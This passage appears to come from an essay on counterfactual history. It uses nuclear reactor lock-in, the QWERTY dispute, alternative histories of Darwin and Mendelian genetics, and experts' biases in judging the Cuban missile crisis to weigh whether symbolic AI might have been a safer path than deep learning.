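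All this explains well why light water spread so quickly after 1960, even though gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate only a few years earlier. It doesn't explain why the rivals failed to catch up, unless an early lead alone can keep a better technology out for good.

### How an early lead can settle the matter

Cowan takes that part of his argument from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who studied technologies with increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes the technology more valuable to the next adopter. Two causes are learning from use and compatibility. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge if more of the railways it connects with use the same one.

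Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive before there is a rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers choose at random at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else chooses it too. A dog running into the road on the first morning might determine which side wins. The winning side needn't be the better one, and offering a few drivers a small reward to switch wouldn't change the result.

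Arthur's model has two equally common kinds of buyer, who arrive in an unpredictable order. In an example with invented numbers, six power companies buy reactors, and three prefer light-water reactors while three prefer gas-cooled ones. Each company values its preferred design at 10 points and the other at 5, and every plant already built adds 2 points to the value of its design.

- If the three that prefer light water come first, they build three light-water plants. The next company prefers gas, which is worth 10 points to it, but light water is now worth 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. It buys light water, and so do the other two. Light water wins 6–0.
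- If the three that prefer gas come first, the same arithmetic makes gas win 6–0.
- If the two types take turns, the score is 3–3 and either technology could still win.

The customers and their tastes are the same each time, and only the order differs. Under these numbers a lead of three plants is permanent. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, treats the lead as a random walk, a number that moves up or down by one with each purchase until it reaches a limit. If light water is ahead by x plants, its chance of winning is

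(x + 3) ÷ 6

The chance is 50 per cent from a level start, 67 per cent with a lead of one plant, and 83 per cent with a lead of two. The Navy in effect gave light water its lead before most civilian buyers arrived.

A worse technology can win even when all the buyers have the same tastes. Suppose light water starts at 10 points and gains 1 with each plant, while gas starts at 8 and would gain 3. The first company does best by buying light water. That raises light water to 11, so each later company also does best by buying it. After ten plants light water is worth 20 points, but ten gas plants would have made gas worth 38.

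Arthur kept the model simple by leaving out owners who could cut prices to promote their technology, and buyers who look ahead. The reactor market had both. General Electric and Westinghouse risked their own money to establish light water, and the Navy chose it for stated reasons. So luck mattered less in the nuclear case than in the island example, and powerful organisations that wanted a particular result mattered more. Companies may have reinforced deep learning in the same way by designing chips and software around it.

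### The keyboard dispute

The best-known story of lock-in is about the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with an inferior layout because everyone had already learned it. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes his main evidence, a report that typists in US Navy experiments became so much faster on the rival Dvorak layout that retraining them paid for itself within ten days.

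The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was better than QWERTY and found it weak. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the layout, seems to have been involved in the Navy tests, and a 1956 government study found no advantage in retraining typists. If the Dvorak keyboard was no better, typists lost nothing by staying with QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis also asked when lock-in counts as a mistake. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the influence of past choices on present ones, which Mises Daily summarises. In the mildest, a decision simply lasts. In a stronger form, people regret a choice they made without good information. Only "third-degree" path dependence is a real market failure, because people could have known they were getting the worse technology and avoided it, but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis think such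 cases are rare, since anyone who sees a better option can usually make money by helping others switch to it. In Arthur's model, for example, a company that knew gas would reach 38 points could sell the first few plants at a loss.

Light water doesn't look like a third-degree case, because nobody in 1954 could have known that it was the wrong choice, if it was. Cowan describes a summary of cost studies from 1954 in which a boiling-water reactor, one kind of light-water design, was cheapest at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. A fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs, came next at 0.65 cents, followed by a pressurised light-water reactor at 0.68. A sodium-cooled reactor with graphite was the most expensive at 1.03 cents, but the summary's author warned that even the gap between it and the boiling-water reactor might fall within the margin of error.

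These estimates also make it harder to say what would have happened instead. The smallest plausible change to history is that the Atomic Energy Commission gets the extra research it wanted before Shippingport. But its researchers would have seen figures that already favoured light water, and the Navy would still have been training engineers to work with it, so light water could easily have won a few years later.

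David rejected the keyboard critics' account of the facts, and his defenders have continued the argument. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, thinks Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl's attempt to rescue David's position fails, mostly because they misunderstand Liebowitz and Margolis's claim. A better reply is that history can determine which technology survives even if nobody made an avoidable mistake. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, an article on QWERTY, set out conditions for path dependence, such as a reason for the initial state to last and signs that it still matters long afterwards. A technology can meet those conditions whether it is better or worse than its rivals.

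The third-degree test is too strict for a claim about safety, because a world that adopts a more dangerous technology in good faith is still more dangerous. The argument from profit is also weaker here. A typist who switches to a faster keyboard gets the benefit herself, but much of the benefit of a safer reactor goes to people who live downwind and have no part in the sale. In 1957 Congress also capped what the American nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. So even if investors had recognised a safer design, they would have had only a limited financial reason to back it.

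### Paper reactors and working ones

None of this shows that the losing designs were safer. Cowan calls a technology superior if its survival would have brought the greatest net benefit, which covers much more than accidents. One of his measures is how steadily each type of reactor ran. Heavy-water reactors did best, but the figures don't adjust for differences in national regulation. Lindberg blames lock-in for light-water reactors' inefficient use of fuel and poor performance on waste, but a reactor with both faults could still be the least likely to melt down.

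In 1953 Rickover contrasted "academic" reactors with "practical" ones. Academic reactors look simple, cheap and quick to build because they exist only as studies, while the reactors people are actually building are late, expensive and complicated. In an earlier example from his own field, the physicist Philip Abelson sketched a nuclear submarine with a reactor cooled by liquid metal in 1945. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1970), Navy researchers predicted that a concerted effort could have one running in about two years, but Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, did not run on nuclear power until 1955.

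Anyone who compares the known faults of light-water reactors with the promised virtues of an unbuilt rival is comparing a practical reactor with an academic one. The National Research Council committee acknowledged this difficulty in its review. Its descriptions of new designs came from the companies selling them, and it said it had not independently verified all the information they supplied.

The most thorough sceptical review is *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021), which the physicist Edwin Lyman wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long criticised the nuclear industry. It covers modern designs cooled by sodium, helium or molten salt, but not Canada's heavy-water reactors or Britain's older gas-cooled ones. Many of the modern designs descend from ideas of the 1950s, so Lyman's findings have some bearing on whether a safer design was passed over.

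Lyman judges the sodium and molten-salt designs to be less safe than light water. Sodium burns in air or water, and if it boils in a fast reactor, the power usually climbs. He warns that if a molten-salt reactor loses cooling, the hot fuel could wreck it within minutes, even though, as supporters point out, the fuel can't melt down because it is already liquid. He gives no verdict on high-temperature gas reactors, for lack of information. Their fuel is made of tiny coated grains that can hold in radioactive material up to about 1,600°C. Above that temperature they leak much faster, and some companies plan to leave out the leak-tight building that surrounds a light-water reactor.

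In a self-published reply, *Advanced isn't always better*, Kurt Smithpeters (2022) objects that Lyman compares a well-understood reactor with reactors that have not finished their commercial trials. In his view, a poor rating means only that testing is unfinished. He also points to an experiment in April 1986, when operators in Idaho switched off the coolant pumps of a small sodium-cooled reactor. The reaction slowed and the reactor cooled itself.

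Smithpeters has a point, and Lyman concedes part of it. Lyman says he relied mainly on qualitative judgement because nobody has studied the new designs as rigorously as light-water reactors. But Smithpeters makes the opposite mistake when he treats the remaining hazards as engineering tasks that developers will complete. He writes that sodium-cooled reactors have run for decades without trouble from sodium reactions, yet a sodium leak started a fire at Japan's Monju reactor in 1995. The Idaho test is evidence that one small reactor could survive the loss of its pumps. Lyman doubts that it covers every realistic accident, and Smithpeters agrees that it doesn't.

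More operating experience could settle part of this disagreement, but it has been slow to arrive. In congressional testimony, Greenwald (2026) said that the new American designs that don't use light water are demonstration projects, due for completion in the 2020s and early 2030s.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI, since a symbolic system as versatile as a chatbot exists only on paper. Arguments that symbolic AI would have been a safer path should therefore rely on systems that people actually used.

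### The record in Britain and at Chernobyl

Britain's gas-cooled power stations provide that kind of evidence. None has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, though some fuel melted in a single channel at Chapelcross in Scotland in 1967. The stations also eventually became reliable, and Cowan notes that the advanced gas-cooled reactors ran more dependably than other types from the mid-1980s.

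Britain's gas-cooled power reactors have had no major meltdown accidents, but their record is too short to show much about whether they are safer than light-water reactors. They have run for roughly 1,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Light-water power reactors worldwide have run for about 15,000, with two major meltdown accidents, at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. If gas-cooled reactors had accidents at the same rate, the expected number would be 2 × 1,500 ÷ 15,000 = 0.2, and the chance of having none would be about 82 per cent. Even at twice the light-water rate, the chance of no accidents would be 67 per cent.

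Many of Britain's early reactors were also far smaller than the light-water reactors that melted, and a small reactor has less leftover heat to remove. Lyman observes that spreading the same power through a larger core could make a reactor easier to cool but could also raise its cost. The British stations may therefore owe some of their safety to their size and low power, which the builders of light-water reactors could also have chosen if customers had been willing to pay.

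Britain also had a serious accident with a gas-cooled graphite reactor before its power stations had much of a record. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for bombs caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. It was cooled by air blown straight through the core, so the accident is weak evidence about the safety of a sealed power station cooled by carbon dioxide. It does show that people in a hurry for weapons can build a gas-cooled reactor very badly.

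Chernobyl is an even stronger reason not to judge designs by family. Its reactors used graphite as the moderator, like Britain's, and ordinary water as the coolant, like America's, and the combination was worse than either. Water absorbs some neutrons. When it boiled away, fewer were absorbed while the graphite kept slowing them down, so the chain reaction could speed up and boil more water, which sped it up further. Lyman calls this flaw a major cause of the 1986 explosion. Without the Navy's head start, the world might have ended up with more reactors like Britain's, but possibly also more like Chernobyl's.

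Besides causing accidents, reactors can also help countries make nuclear weapons. Lindberg points out that gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors were well suited to making plutonium for weapons, because operators could change the fuel without shutting them down. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Lyman considers the weapons risk from light-water reactors fairly low, as long as nobody reprocesses their used fuel to extract the plutonium. If heavy-water reactors had become the world standard, there might have been fewer meltdowns but more countries with nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that the total harm would have been smaller.

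### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that applies to reactors and many other technologies. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Light water fits this pattern fairly well. No light-water power station had melted down when Shippingport opened, and by the time of Three Mile Island, American companies were already running dozens of them. Lindberg adds that regulators had written their rules with light water in mind, which makes other reactors harder to license. He expects a loss of confidence in light water to end nuclear projects altogether rather than send buyers to another type of reactor.

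But people knew something about the danger at the start. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate that a very severe accident could kill 3,400 people. People had no way to tell which design was most likely to have such an accident, though they could have learned more if buyers had waited. Cowan cites figures that Irwin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian collected for 1968, when the largest light-water reactor with at least a year's operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

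Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and correct. That favours starting small and expanding slowly, whichever design people choose. Engineers can also sometimes correct a mistake without switching to another design. After 1986, Soviet engineers altered the fuel and added neutron absorbers in the remaining reactors of the Chernobyl type, so that boiling would raise the power much less. Light-water designers drew up reactors that use gravity and natural circulation to cool themselves if the pumps fail, a feature that had been one of the main attractions of the rival designs.

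## Biology without Darwin or Mendel: could a science have gone another way?

The light-water reactor was one of several designs that could have driven a turbine. A defender of the way AI developed could reply that deep learning was more like discovering a fact than choosing a reactor. On this view, neural networks work, so researchers were bound to find that out eventually, and symbolic AI was bound to lose.

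The philosopher Ian Hacking described the general form of this dispute in 1999. Inevitabilists think any successful science would have arrived at roughly the results we have. Contingentists think a different history could have produced a different science that was just as successful. Kidd (2015), in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility*, makes Hacking's version of the inevitabilist claim more exact. In Kidd's version, a correct result is inevitable if any other well-resourced and rigorous investigation of the same subject would have contained or implied it.

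This definition leaves open whether or when anyone would have investigated the subject, and what they would have built with the answer. As *Other Histories, Other Sciences* points out, a person can think that the end results of science are inevitable but the paths to them are highly contingent. Perhaps any civilisation with enough computers would learn that large networks can pick up language from examples. That would not mean the same kind of company had to build them first, or sell them as quickly.

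### What simultaneous discovery can show

The traditional evidence that scientific discoveries are inevitable is that people often make the same ones independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both proposed natural selection. In the spring of 1900, three botanists each published the pattern of inheritance that Gregor Mendel had found in peas 35 years earlier, and his explanation of it. Radick (2016), in *Experimenting with the scientific past*, quotes the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who was sure that six others would have announced the same principles within a year if all three had missed them.

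As an invented example, suppose ten botanists were working on the problem in 1900, each with a 30 per cent chance of solving it. The chance that all ten would fail is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. Without three of them, the chance of failure rises only to 0.7^7, or about 8 per cent, so Kroeber would be right that no individual mattered much.

But all ten relied on the same background, such as universities that paid for plant breeding. If that background had only an even chance of existing by 1900, the chance of no discovery was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.03, or about 51 per cent. We can't infer from the three papers how likely the background was, because they come from a world that had it.

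Mendel's career is evidence that a discovery isn't enough to start a science. He published in 1866, but genetics began to develop as a field only after 1900. Kroeber treated the delay as bad luck for Mendel that didn't matter to history. But a 34-year delay could matter a great deal when the question is about safety.

Scientists can also agree on a result but disagree about what it means. When Mendel crossed yellow-seeded peas with green-seeded ones and bred from the offspring, about a quarter of the next generation had green seeds. His followers explained this ratio by assuming that each egg or pollen cell carries a pure factor for one colour. In *Other Histories, Other Biologies*, Radick (2005) notes that the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon derived the same ratio without assuming that the factors were pure.

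Radick also recalls a BBC debate about the greatest Briton, in which the presenter Jeremy Clarkson argued for the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. Clarkson said that somebody other than Darwin would have thought of natural selection, as Wallace did, but that only Brunel could have built his bridges, ships and railways. On this view, scientific discoveries are inevitable, but technology depends on who builds it.

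AI is partly science and partly technology. Several researchers independently worked out backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, between about 1970 and the mid-1980s, so it is hard to imagine a history in which nobody found it. But those discoveries are not evidence that companies were bound to train enormous networks on text from the internet, or to offer them to the public in the early 2020s.

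### Put up or shut up

Contingentists face an obvious challenge to produce the other science they say was possible. Hacking phrased it as "put up or shut up". *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future* (2021) gives the philosopher Léna Soler's version, which requires that the alternative already exist and be a genuine science that asks similar questions and is of equal value.

Kidd replies that nobody could meet this demand. Science takes a lot of money, a long time and a community of researchers, so a philosopher who thinks molecular biology could have gone differently can't rebuild it alone. The attempt would fail even if the alternative were possible, so its failure is no evidence that the alternative was impossible.

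Soler (2015), in *Why Contingentists Should Not Care*, also rejects the demand. One difficulty is that even if contingentists produced a rival theory, inevitabilists could dismiss it as a passing phase that later research would have corrected. She therefore redefines both positions to take account of how a science develops over the long run.

These replies defeat one argument against alternative sciences, but they give no reason to believe in any particular one. A different science might also be possible in principle but not for us. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* raises the case of aliens whose science is as successful as ours but out of our reach, because we lack their resources or started from a different point. Such an alternative wouldn't support the claim that humanity missed a safer path.

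Kidd goes further and argues that humility requires some form of contingentism, because nobody knows enough to establish that a result was inevitable. He thinks that inevitabilists who instead say a result was inevitable under certain conditions are either making a trivial claim or pretending to know that the conditions were inevitable too.

A claim that one technology would have won can be conditional and still rule out many alternative histories. For example, if neural networks would have overtaken symbolic AI in any world with cheap computing and plentiful digital data, then they would have done so in most of the histories people have in mind when they say that symbolic AI could have won.

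Aylward argues in *Against defaultism and towards localism in the contingency/inevitability conversation* that inevitabilism should not be the default position, and favours settling such questions case by case. Symbolic AI differs from Kidd's example in an important way because its supporters had funding and a research community for decades. It is therefore fairer to ask them what they produced than to ask a lone philosopher for a new biology.

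### Evolution without Darwin

In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), the historian Peter Bowler imagines that Charles Darwin falls overboard early in his voyage on the *Beagle* and drowns. Mason Dentinger reviews this imagined history in *Evolving Without Darwin* (2014). The change is small and plausible, and Bowler knows the rival theories of the period well enough to describe in some detail what might have taken the place of Darwin's theory.

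Biologists in Bowler's world still accept evolution, because many people were already thinking about it, but they have no theory of natural selection until the 1890s, when Weldon and the mathematician Karl Pearson begin to study variation statistically. Bowler thinks Wallace would not have filled the gap, because he had neither the means nor the inclination to launch such a revolution and his theory differed from Darwin's. If Bowler is right, losing one discoverer could delay an idea by more than thirty years, even in a textbook case of simultaneous discovery.

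In the meantime, biologists give more weight to theories in which evolution climbs towards higher forms, much as an embryo grows towards an adult. Christians find this easier to accept than a harsh process with no goal. The study of embryos stays central to biology, whereas in our world biologists pushed it to the margins in the early twentieth century and began to reunite it with the study of evolution only a few decades ago.

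By the present day, Bowler's biologists have reached much the same ideas as ours, but in a different order. Radick thinks the order matters because it affects which ideas scientists treat as central and which as exceptions.

Bowler says he wants to clear Darwin of blame for eugenics and "social Darwinism", the use of evolution to justify competition between people, classes or races. He argues that both would have arisen without Darwin. Herbert Spencer and Francis Galton gave them more material than Darwin did, and theories that ranked living things as higher and lower would have suited them even better. People also cited Darwin in support of incompatible policies, such as free markets and imperial conquest, so Bowler concludes that Darwin's theory supplied rhetoric rather than substance.

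That last point is good evidence that Darwin's theory didn't determine anyone's politics, but weaker evidence that the movements would have been just as strong without him, since a prestigious theory can help opposing causes.

Bowler's story also leaves less to chance than its beginning suggests. *Darwinian we are not* (2014) argues that Bowler has to play down contingency after Darwin's death to show biology taking what he calls a more "natural course". People who imagine AI developing at its natural pace without competition between companies make the same assumption, and they need to explain why that pace would be the natural one.

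### Genetics according to Weldon

Radick starts from a different early death, that of Weldon, an Oxford professor and a leading critic of the biologists who built a new science on Mendel's peas. Mendel had sorted his seeds into yellow and green, but in 1902 Weldon published a colour plate showing peas from commercial breeders in every shade from yellow to green.

Weldon accepted that Mendel's patterns were real, but thought they appeared because Mendel had bred so much variation out of his plants. He believed that a breeder who made different choices could produce peas in which green was dominant over yellow. In his view, the effect of anything an organism inherits depends on what else it inherits, the rest of its body and its surroundings.

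Someone who has learned to think of a "gene for" intellectual disability may not think to look for a diet that prevents it. Children with phenylketonuria, an example the biologist Peter Medawar used in 1977, can't process phenylalanine, a substance found in most protein, and it damages their brains. The condition follows Mendel's rules exactly, yet a special diet from birth can prevent the damage.

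Weldon died of pneumonia in 1906, aged 46, with his book on inheritance unfinished. According to a talk summary from the Santa Fe Institute, Radick argues in *Disputed Inheritance* (2023) that if Weldon had lived to publish it, biologists might not have put a deterministic idea of the gene at the centre of their subject. This counterfactual requires only a very small change to history, Weldon's recovery from pneumonia.

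It is less clear that one more book would have redirected genetics. *Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum* (Jamieson and Radick, 2017) itself names several scientists who later made Weldon's point without changing the field. In 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students, famous for their work on fruit flies, wrote that every trait results from hereditary factors interacting with each other and with the environment. They then wrote at length about chromosomes and patterns of inheritance and never returned to the point. Hermann Muller, Lancelot Hogben and Medawar each made it again over the next six decades.

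Perhaps the idea failed to take over because Mendelian crosses gave researchers clearer results to work with. In that case, Weldon would probably have failed too. Or perhaps it failed because these later scientists spoke up after Mendelism already had the laboratories, students and textbooks. Radick's argument depends on the second explanation, which is about lock-in, like Cowan's claim about reactors.

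### Nine lectures in Leeds

Radick sees an advantage in studying lost scientific arguments rather than lost battles, because people can still revive the losing side's ideas and see what effect they have. He did this with Annie Jamieson and Jenny Lewis at the University of Leeds in autumn 2013, to find out whether students who learned genetics Weldon's way would become less prone to genetic determinism, the belief that genes fix people's traits almost regardless of their environment.

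Jamieson, a developmental biologist turned historian, wrote and taught the course. In the first lecture, she explained that queen and worker bees develop differently from the same genes because they eat different food, while mice on the same food grow fat or stay thin depending on one gene. She then drew the causes of heart disease one at a time until they formed a tangle, and asked the students to find the "gene for" heart disease. She spoke of genes "involved in" a trait and left out Mendel's peas. She didn't cover his patterns of inheritance until the seventh lecture.

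The comparison group took the university's standard introduction to genetics, which starts with Mendel. Both groups filled in the same survey before and after their course. Each answer to the questions on determinism scored from −2 to +2, and a lower total meant that the student's views were less determinist.

| | Weldonian course | Standard course |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 28 second-year humanities students | 28 first-year biology students |
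| Teaching | 9 lectures of 50 minutes | 33 one-hour lectures and 3 three-hour problem classes |
| Average determinism score before | −3.87 | −4.46 |
| Average determinism score after | −6.75 | −4.29 |
| Change | −2.88 | +0.17 |

The fall in the Weldonian group was statistically significant, and the small rise in the other group was not. The surveys also measured optimism about what genetics will do for medicine, on a scale that went up to 24. Optimism fell by 0.96 points in the Weldonian group and rose by 0.96 in the other. Neither change was significant alone, but the difference between the two groups' changes was significant.

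The Weldonian students don't seem to have learned less. Both groups gained about one mark out of 16 on basic knowledge, and nobody on the Weldonian course failed its final exam.

Jamieson and Radick rightly call their results "no more than indicative". The groups differed in subject, year, teacher and workload, and students were not randomly assigned to courses. The Weldonian students were volunteers who each received £100, while the others got a £15 voucher. Seven of the 35 biology students who began the study dropped out, and those seven had been significantly less determinist than the rest. Nobody followed up the Weldonian group systematically to see whether the effect lasted.

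The survey's determinism questions also scored only 0.47 on a standard measure of how consistently people answer related questions, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. One group changed significantly and the other did not, but this doesn't establish that they changed by different amounts. Jamieson and Radick report a direct test of that difference for optimism, but not for determinism.

Another problem, which they don't list among their limitations, is that the last lecture covered the "problems of genetic determinism". The students may have learned to reject determinism from that lecture, whether or not leaving out Mendel's peas had any effect. A fairer test would add the same lecture to the standard course.

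Even a perfect version of the experiment would test only one part of Radick's counterfactual, which is whether the way people learn genetics affects what they believe about genes. It couldn't show that Weldon's side could have won.

Radick thinks the results also suggest that Weldon's approach had no built-in flaw that doomed it to the margins, but they are weak evidence for that. Jamieson's lectures covered DNA, chromosome maps and inherited diseases, much of which biologists had learned by working in the Mendelian tradition. Weldon's followers in 1920 would have had to discover these things themselves. An engineer who builds a symbolic system today has the same advantage, since the system may depend on computers, data and ideas that symbolic researchers in the 1980s didn't have.

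Larger studies could at least settle the part of the argument about teaching. REF 2021, a British assessment of university research, records a $1.2 million American grant for a follow-up project co-led by Radick. According to BSCS's *Honoring the Complexity of Genetics*, the project planned to try out new genetics lessons in undergraduate classes in autumn 2022.

### Wishful thinking

The historian Richard Evans is the best-known critic of counterfactual history. In *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, a review of a book by Lebow, Evans (2014) calls most counterfactual history wishful thinking. He also accuses the people who write it of inconsistency, because they assume that chance governs history when they save the archduke, but then treat everything afterwards as the certain result. Lebow gets several contradictory worlds from the same event, which Evans takes as a sign that the method is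 arbitrary.

Some counterfactual histories deserve the charge of wishful thinking. The Irish Times review *A strange sense of history* cites Niall Ferguson's argument that if Britain had stayed neutral in 1914, it would have kept its empire while a victorious Germany created something like the European Union. The reviewer thinks we learn more from this argument about the wishes of conservative British Eurosceptics than about 1914.

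It is unfair to charge Lebow with determinism, because he describes several possibilities and says how likely each one is, as anyone unsure what would have followed ought to do. The charge is fair against an author who tells a single story as if it had to happen.

Evans uses counterfactuals himself. Radick quotes a 1997 essay in which Evans wrote that Nazi ideology could not have developed as it did without the language of social Darwinism. Bowler could accept this and add that other evolutionists would have supplied similar language. The two historians therefore disagree about a counterfactual, which they can debate with evidence from the period.

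Dagg (2019), in *Motives and merits of counterfactual histories of science*, offers a way to check counterfactual histories for wishful thinking without guessing at their authors' motives. Dagg distinguishes "homing" histories, designed to reach a chosen ending, from "scouting" histories, which were open-ended when their authors began. Dagg divides a counterfactual history into its point of departure, the story that follows and the alternative result, and finds that the two kinds differ in all three.

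For each part, a reader can ask a question along these lines:

- **Point of departure:** Did the author choose it because the record shows that events could easily have gone otherwise, or because it leads to the right ending?
- **Story:** Does the author follow developments that spoil the ending as well as those that help it?
- **Result:** Did the author know the result before working out the steps?

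Dagg classes Radick's history as scouting, which refutes the claim that all such histories are wishful thinking. Bowler's is homing, by his own account, but Dagg thinks we can still learn from it that natural selection has no necessary connection with the social evils people blame on it.

This seems right, since a lawyer who sets out to clear a client can still find good evidence. But it also means we can't tell from the label whether a history is true. A scouting history can be wrong because its author is ignorant, and its author may still have preferences. Jamieson and Radick, for example, openly want to combat genetic determinism. Their survey protects against that preference better than an open-ended story could, because the students' scores might have stayed the same.

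Most claims that symbolic AI would have been safer are homing histories, because they begin with the safer world and look for a way to reach it. A historian who scouts instead could start with a real decision that nearly went the other way, such as whether to renew funding for a large symbolic project. The historian would then have to follow the consequences, even if the project still failed or succeeded with the military as its first customer.

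## Experts and the Cuban missile crisis: how reliable is judgement about what might have been?

A historian who follows an open-ended story still has to judge how likely each event was. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Lebow tested how specialists in world politics make these judgements. One of their main cases was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, some of his advisers pressed for an air strike, and after thirteen days Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

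### Defending a theory against near misses

A covering law is a general rule that scholars use to explain particular events. One example is the rule that nuclear weapons keep the peace between great powers, because neither side can expect to survive a war. Anyone who believes this rule can use it to explain why the missile crisis ended peacefully, but that explanation looks weaker if the crisis nearly ended in war.

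Tetlock and Lebow surveyed 87 scholars in one study and 63 in another to see how they treated near misses that threatened their theories. Scholars more committed to a theory rejected threatening stories more often, mostly at the later stages, by denying what was supposed to follow from the changed event rather than the event itself. Commitment had an average correlation of 0.54 with rejecting the connecting principle or the lasting effects, but only 0.29 with rejecting the antecedent (the changed event). Squaring these correlations gives the rough share of variation in answers that goes along with commitment, which is about 29 per cent for the later stages and 8 per cent for the antecedent.

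The difference makes sense. Documents show that Kennedy's advisers were divided, so a believer in deterrence gains little by denying that Kennedy could have chosen the air strike. But no document can show what Khrushchev would have done after a strike, so the believer can use deterrence theory to answer that question.

The surveys don't prove that anybody was being unreasonable, since scholars with good evidence that deterrence works should doubt stories in which it fails. Some scholars may also have come to believe in deterrence because they found few near misses in the record. The danger is circular reasoning, in which a scholar uses deterrence theory to dismiss near misses and then counts their scarcity as support for the theory.

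Arguments about AI probably follow the same pattern. Someone who thinks deep learning was inevitable and someone who thinks the field took a wrong turn can agree that a funder might have cancelled a neural network project. The first will insist that another laboratory would have done the work, while the second will expect the cancellation to have changed everything. Arguing about the funder would waste their time, because they disagree about what would have happened after the cancellation.

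### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Probabilities allow a stricter test, because some sets of answers must be wrong whatever the truth is. The probability that the missile crisis would end in peace and the probability that it would end in war must add up to 1. In their first experiment, with 76 experts, Tetlock and Lebow asked one group for the probability of peace and another for the probability of war. The two groups' answers added up to 1.19.

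Call the first group's answer p and the second group's w. The second group's answer implies that the probability of peace was 1 − w, so the two groups disagree about peace by

p − (1 − w) = p + w − 1 = 0.19

Asking about war instead of peace therefore moved the implied probability of peace by 19 percentage points, though the historical facts were the same.

People seem to answer a question like this by looking for reasons why the event it mentions might happen. If the question is about peace, they think of Kennedy's caution and the secret bargain over American missiles in Turkey, but if it is about war, they think of the American spy plane that a Soviet missile shot down over Cuba on 27 October.

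In two further experiments, experts judged an outcome as a whole to be more probable when Tetlock and Lebow split it into more scenarios. For example, an expert might consider separately whether many people would have died in the missile crisis, whether the fighting would have spread beyond the Caribbean, and whether anyone would have used nuclear weapons, instead of considering every violent ending at once.

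Suppose an expert gives all the violent endings together a probability of 0.2. Asked about four kinds of violent ending one at a time, the same expert might say 0.1, 0.1, 0.08 and 0.05, which add up to 0.33. The expert has learned nothing new about 1962, so at least one of the totals is wrong. The larger total may be the better one, since the expert may have overlooked some kinds of violent ending the first time.

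People also believe a story more when it is detailed. This error is related to the previous one, but dividing war into four kinds leaves its true probability unchanged, whereas adding details to a story can only make it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely the same break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion gave them a reason for the break, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

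The splitting effect is a particular danger for anyone who adds up the probabilities of alternative histories of AI. An analyst who considers six safer paths one by one and gives each a probability of 0.1 will reach a total of 0.6, but may have overestimated each one. If the same analyst would have said 0.3 when asked about "any safer path", half of the 0.6 comes from splitting the question into six.

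Telling experts to be more open-minded won't solve both problems. In his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain the world through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. The hedgehogs were quicker to dismiss near misses that threatened their theories, but the foxes were more easily misled by splitting.

### What people would have expected at the time

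All these experts knew that the crisis had ended peacefully. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how such knowledge affects judgement, using a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. His participants read a short account of the conflict and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group received only the account. Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had happened.

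People who hadn't heard the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figure rose from 21 to 38 per cent. The supposed results contradicted each other, so the groups can't all have been correcting their estimates towards the truth. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had heard a result to answer as they would have without it, and they largely failed. They didn't notice how much the result had changed their view of the evidence.

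This is hindsight bias, and it should make us suspicious of how obvious the success of deep learning now seems. The natural remedy, imagining in detail how things might have gone otherwise, also led Tetlock and Lebow's experts to give too much probability to too many alternatives. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Scoring a counterfactual

Tetlock and Lebow could show that their experts' answers were inconsistent, but not how likely war really was. Measuring that likelihood would require rerunning the crisis many times. Computer simulations can be rerun, so researchers have used simulated worlds to score counterfactual judgements.

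Suppose programmers change one thing in a game, replay it 1,000 times, and see the Inca win in 300 of the replays. The probability of an Inca victory in the changed game, q, is about 0.3. A common way to score a forecast, f, is to take the squared difference between it and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Averaged over many replays, this measure, the Brier score, comes to

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

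The last term is luck, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. The first term is the forecaster's own error, which is 0.04 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.0025 for a forecast of 0.35. Historians can't calculate either term, because they see a single result and never learn q.

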